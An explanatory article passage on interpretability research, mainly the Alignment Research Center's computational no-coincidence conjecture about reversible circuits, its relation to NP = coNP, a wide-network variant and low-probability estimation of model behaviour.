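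Even a much better classifier couldn't find a goal that isn't in the weights. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the target's position was in the text the model received, just as Donkey Kong was in the cartridge. From the weights alone, you could at best learn how the model would behave if somebody gave it a target.

### Is there always a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes a more hopeful view. The Center, which looks for explanations of what neural networks do, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up 10 per cent of the digits of π, although nobody has proved it. If 3 turned out to make up 11 per cent, they would expect to find an explanation.

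A trained network is similarly surprising, because it does its task far better than a network with random weights would. If Gowers is right, something about its structure should explain why.

To make the idea precise, the Center uses *reversible circuits*, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of the same length and never give the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so you would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of there being none is about 1 in 10 to the power of 445.

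Some circuits do have this property, and for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns ten zeros at the end into ten ones. The Center's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* says, roughly, that there is always a reason of some kind and that it is short enough to check. More exactly, it says that there is a fast checking program such that:

1. For every circuit with the property, some short hint makes the program accept the circuit.
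2. For 99 per cent of random circuits, no hint makes the program accept.

"Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the hint's length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The hint serves as an explanation, and the second condition rules out a program that accepts everything.

The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone could find the hint quickly. Even if it is true, and something similar is true of neural networks, there might be short explanations that are easy to check but hopelessly hard to find. The explanations also don't need to make sense to a person. The Alignment Research Center wants computers to use them, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also mentions a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons.

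If the conjecture said 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false. In a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author says that many theoretical computer scientists think the 99 per cent version is false too. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. This could make the conjecture easier to refute, since a counterexample to any stronger version would mean that either the conjecture or the extra assumption is wrong.

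In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the idea closer to real networks. They show that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function each neuron applies is non-linear and averages to zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. They propose using such networks for the conjecture in place of reversible circuits.

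Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. A refutation might have more practical effect, since the Center says one could make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change its research direction.

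Some of its researchers have since moved to simpler models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk that FAR.AI published, describes their conjecture that if you can estimate something by running a model on random inputs, you can estimate it at least as well by analysing the model's structure. The conjecture would give investigators a practical test of whether they have found a mechanism. For example, a good explanation of the network that steers a mouse through mazes would have to predict, at least as accurately as a batch of trial runs, how often the mouse goes to the corner.
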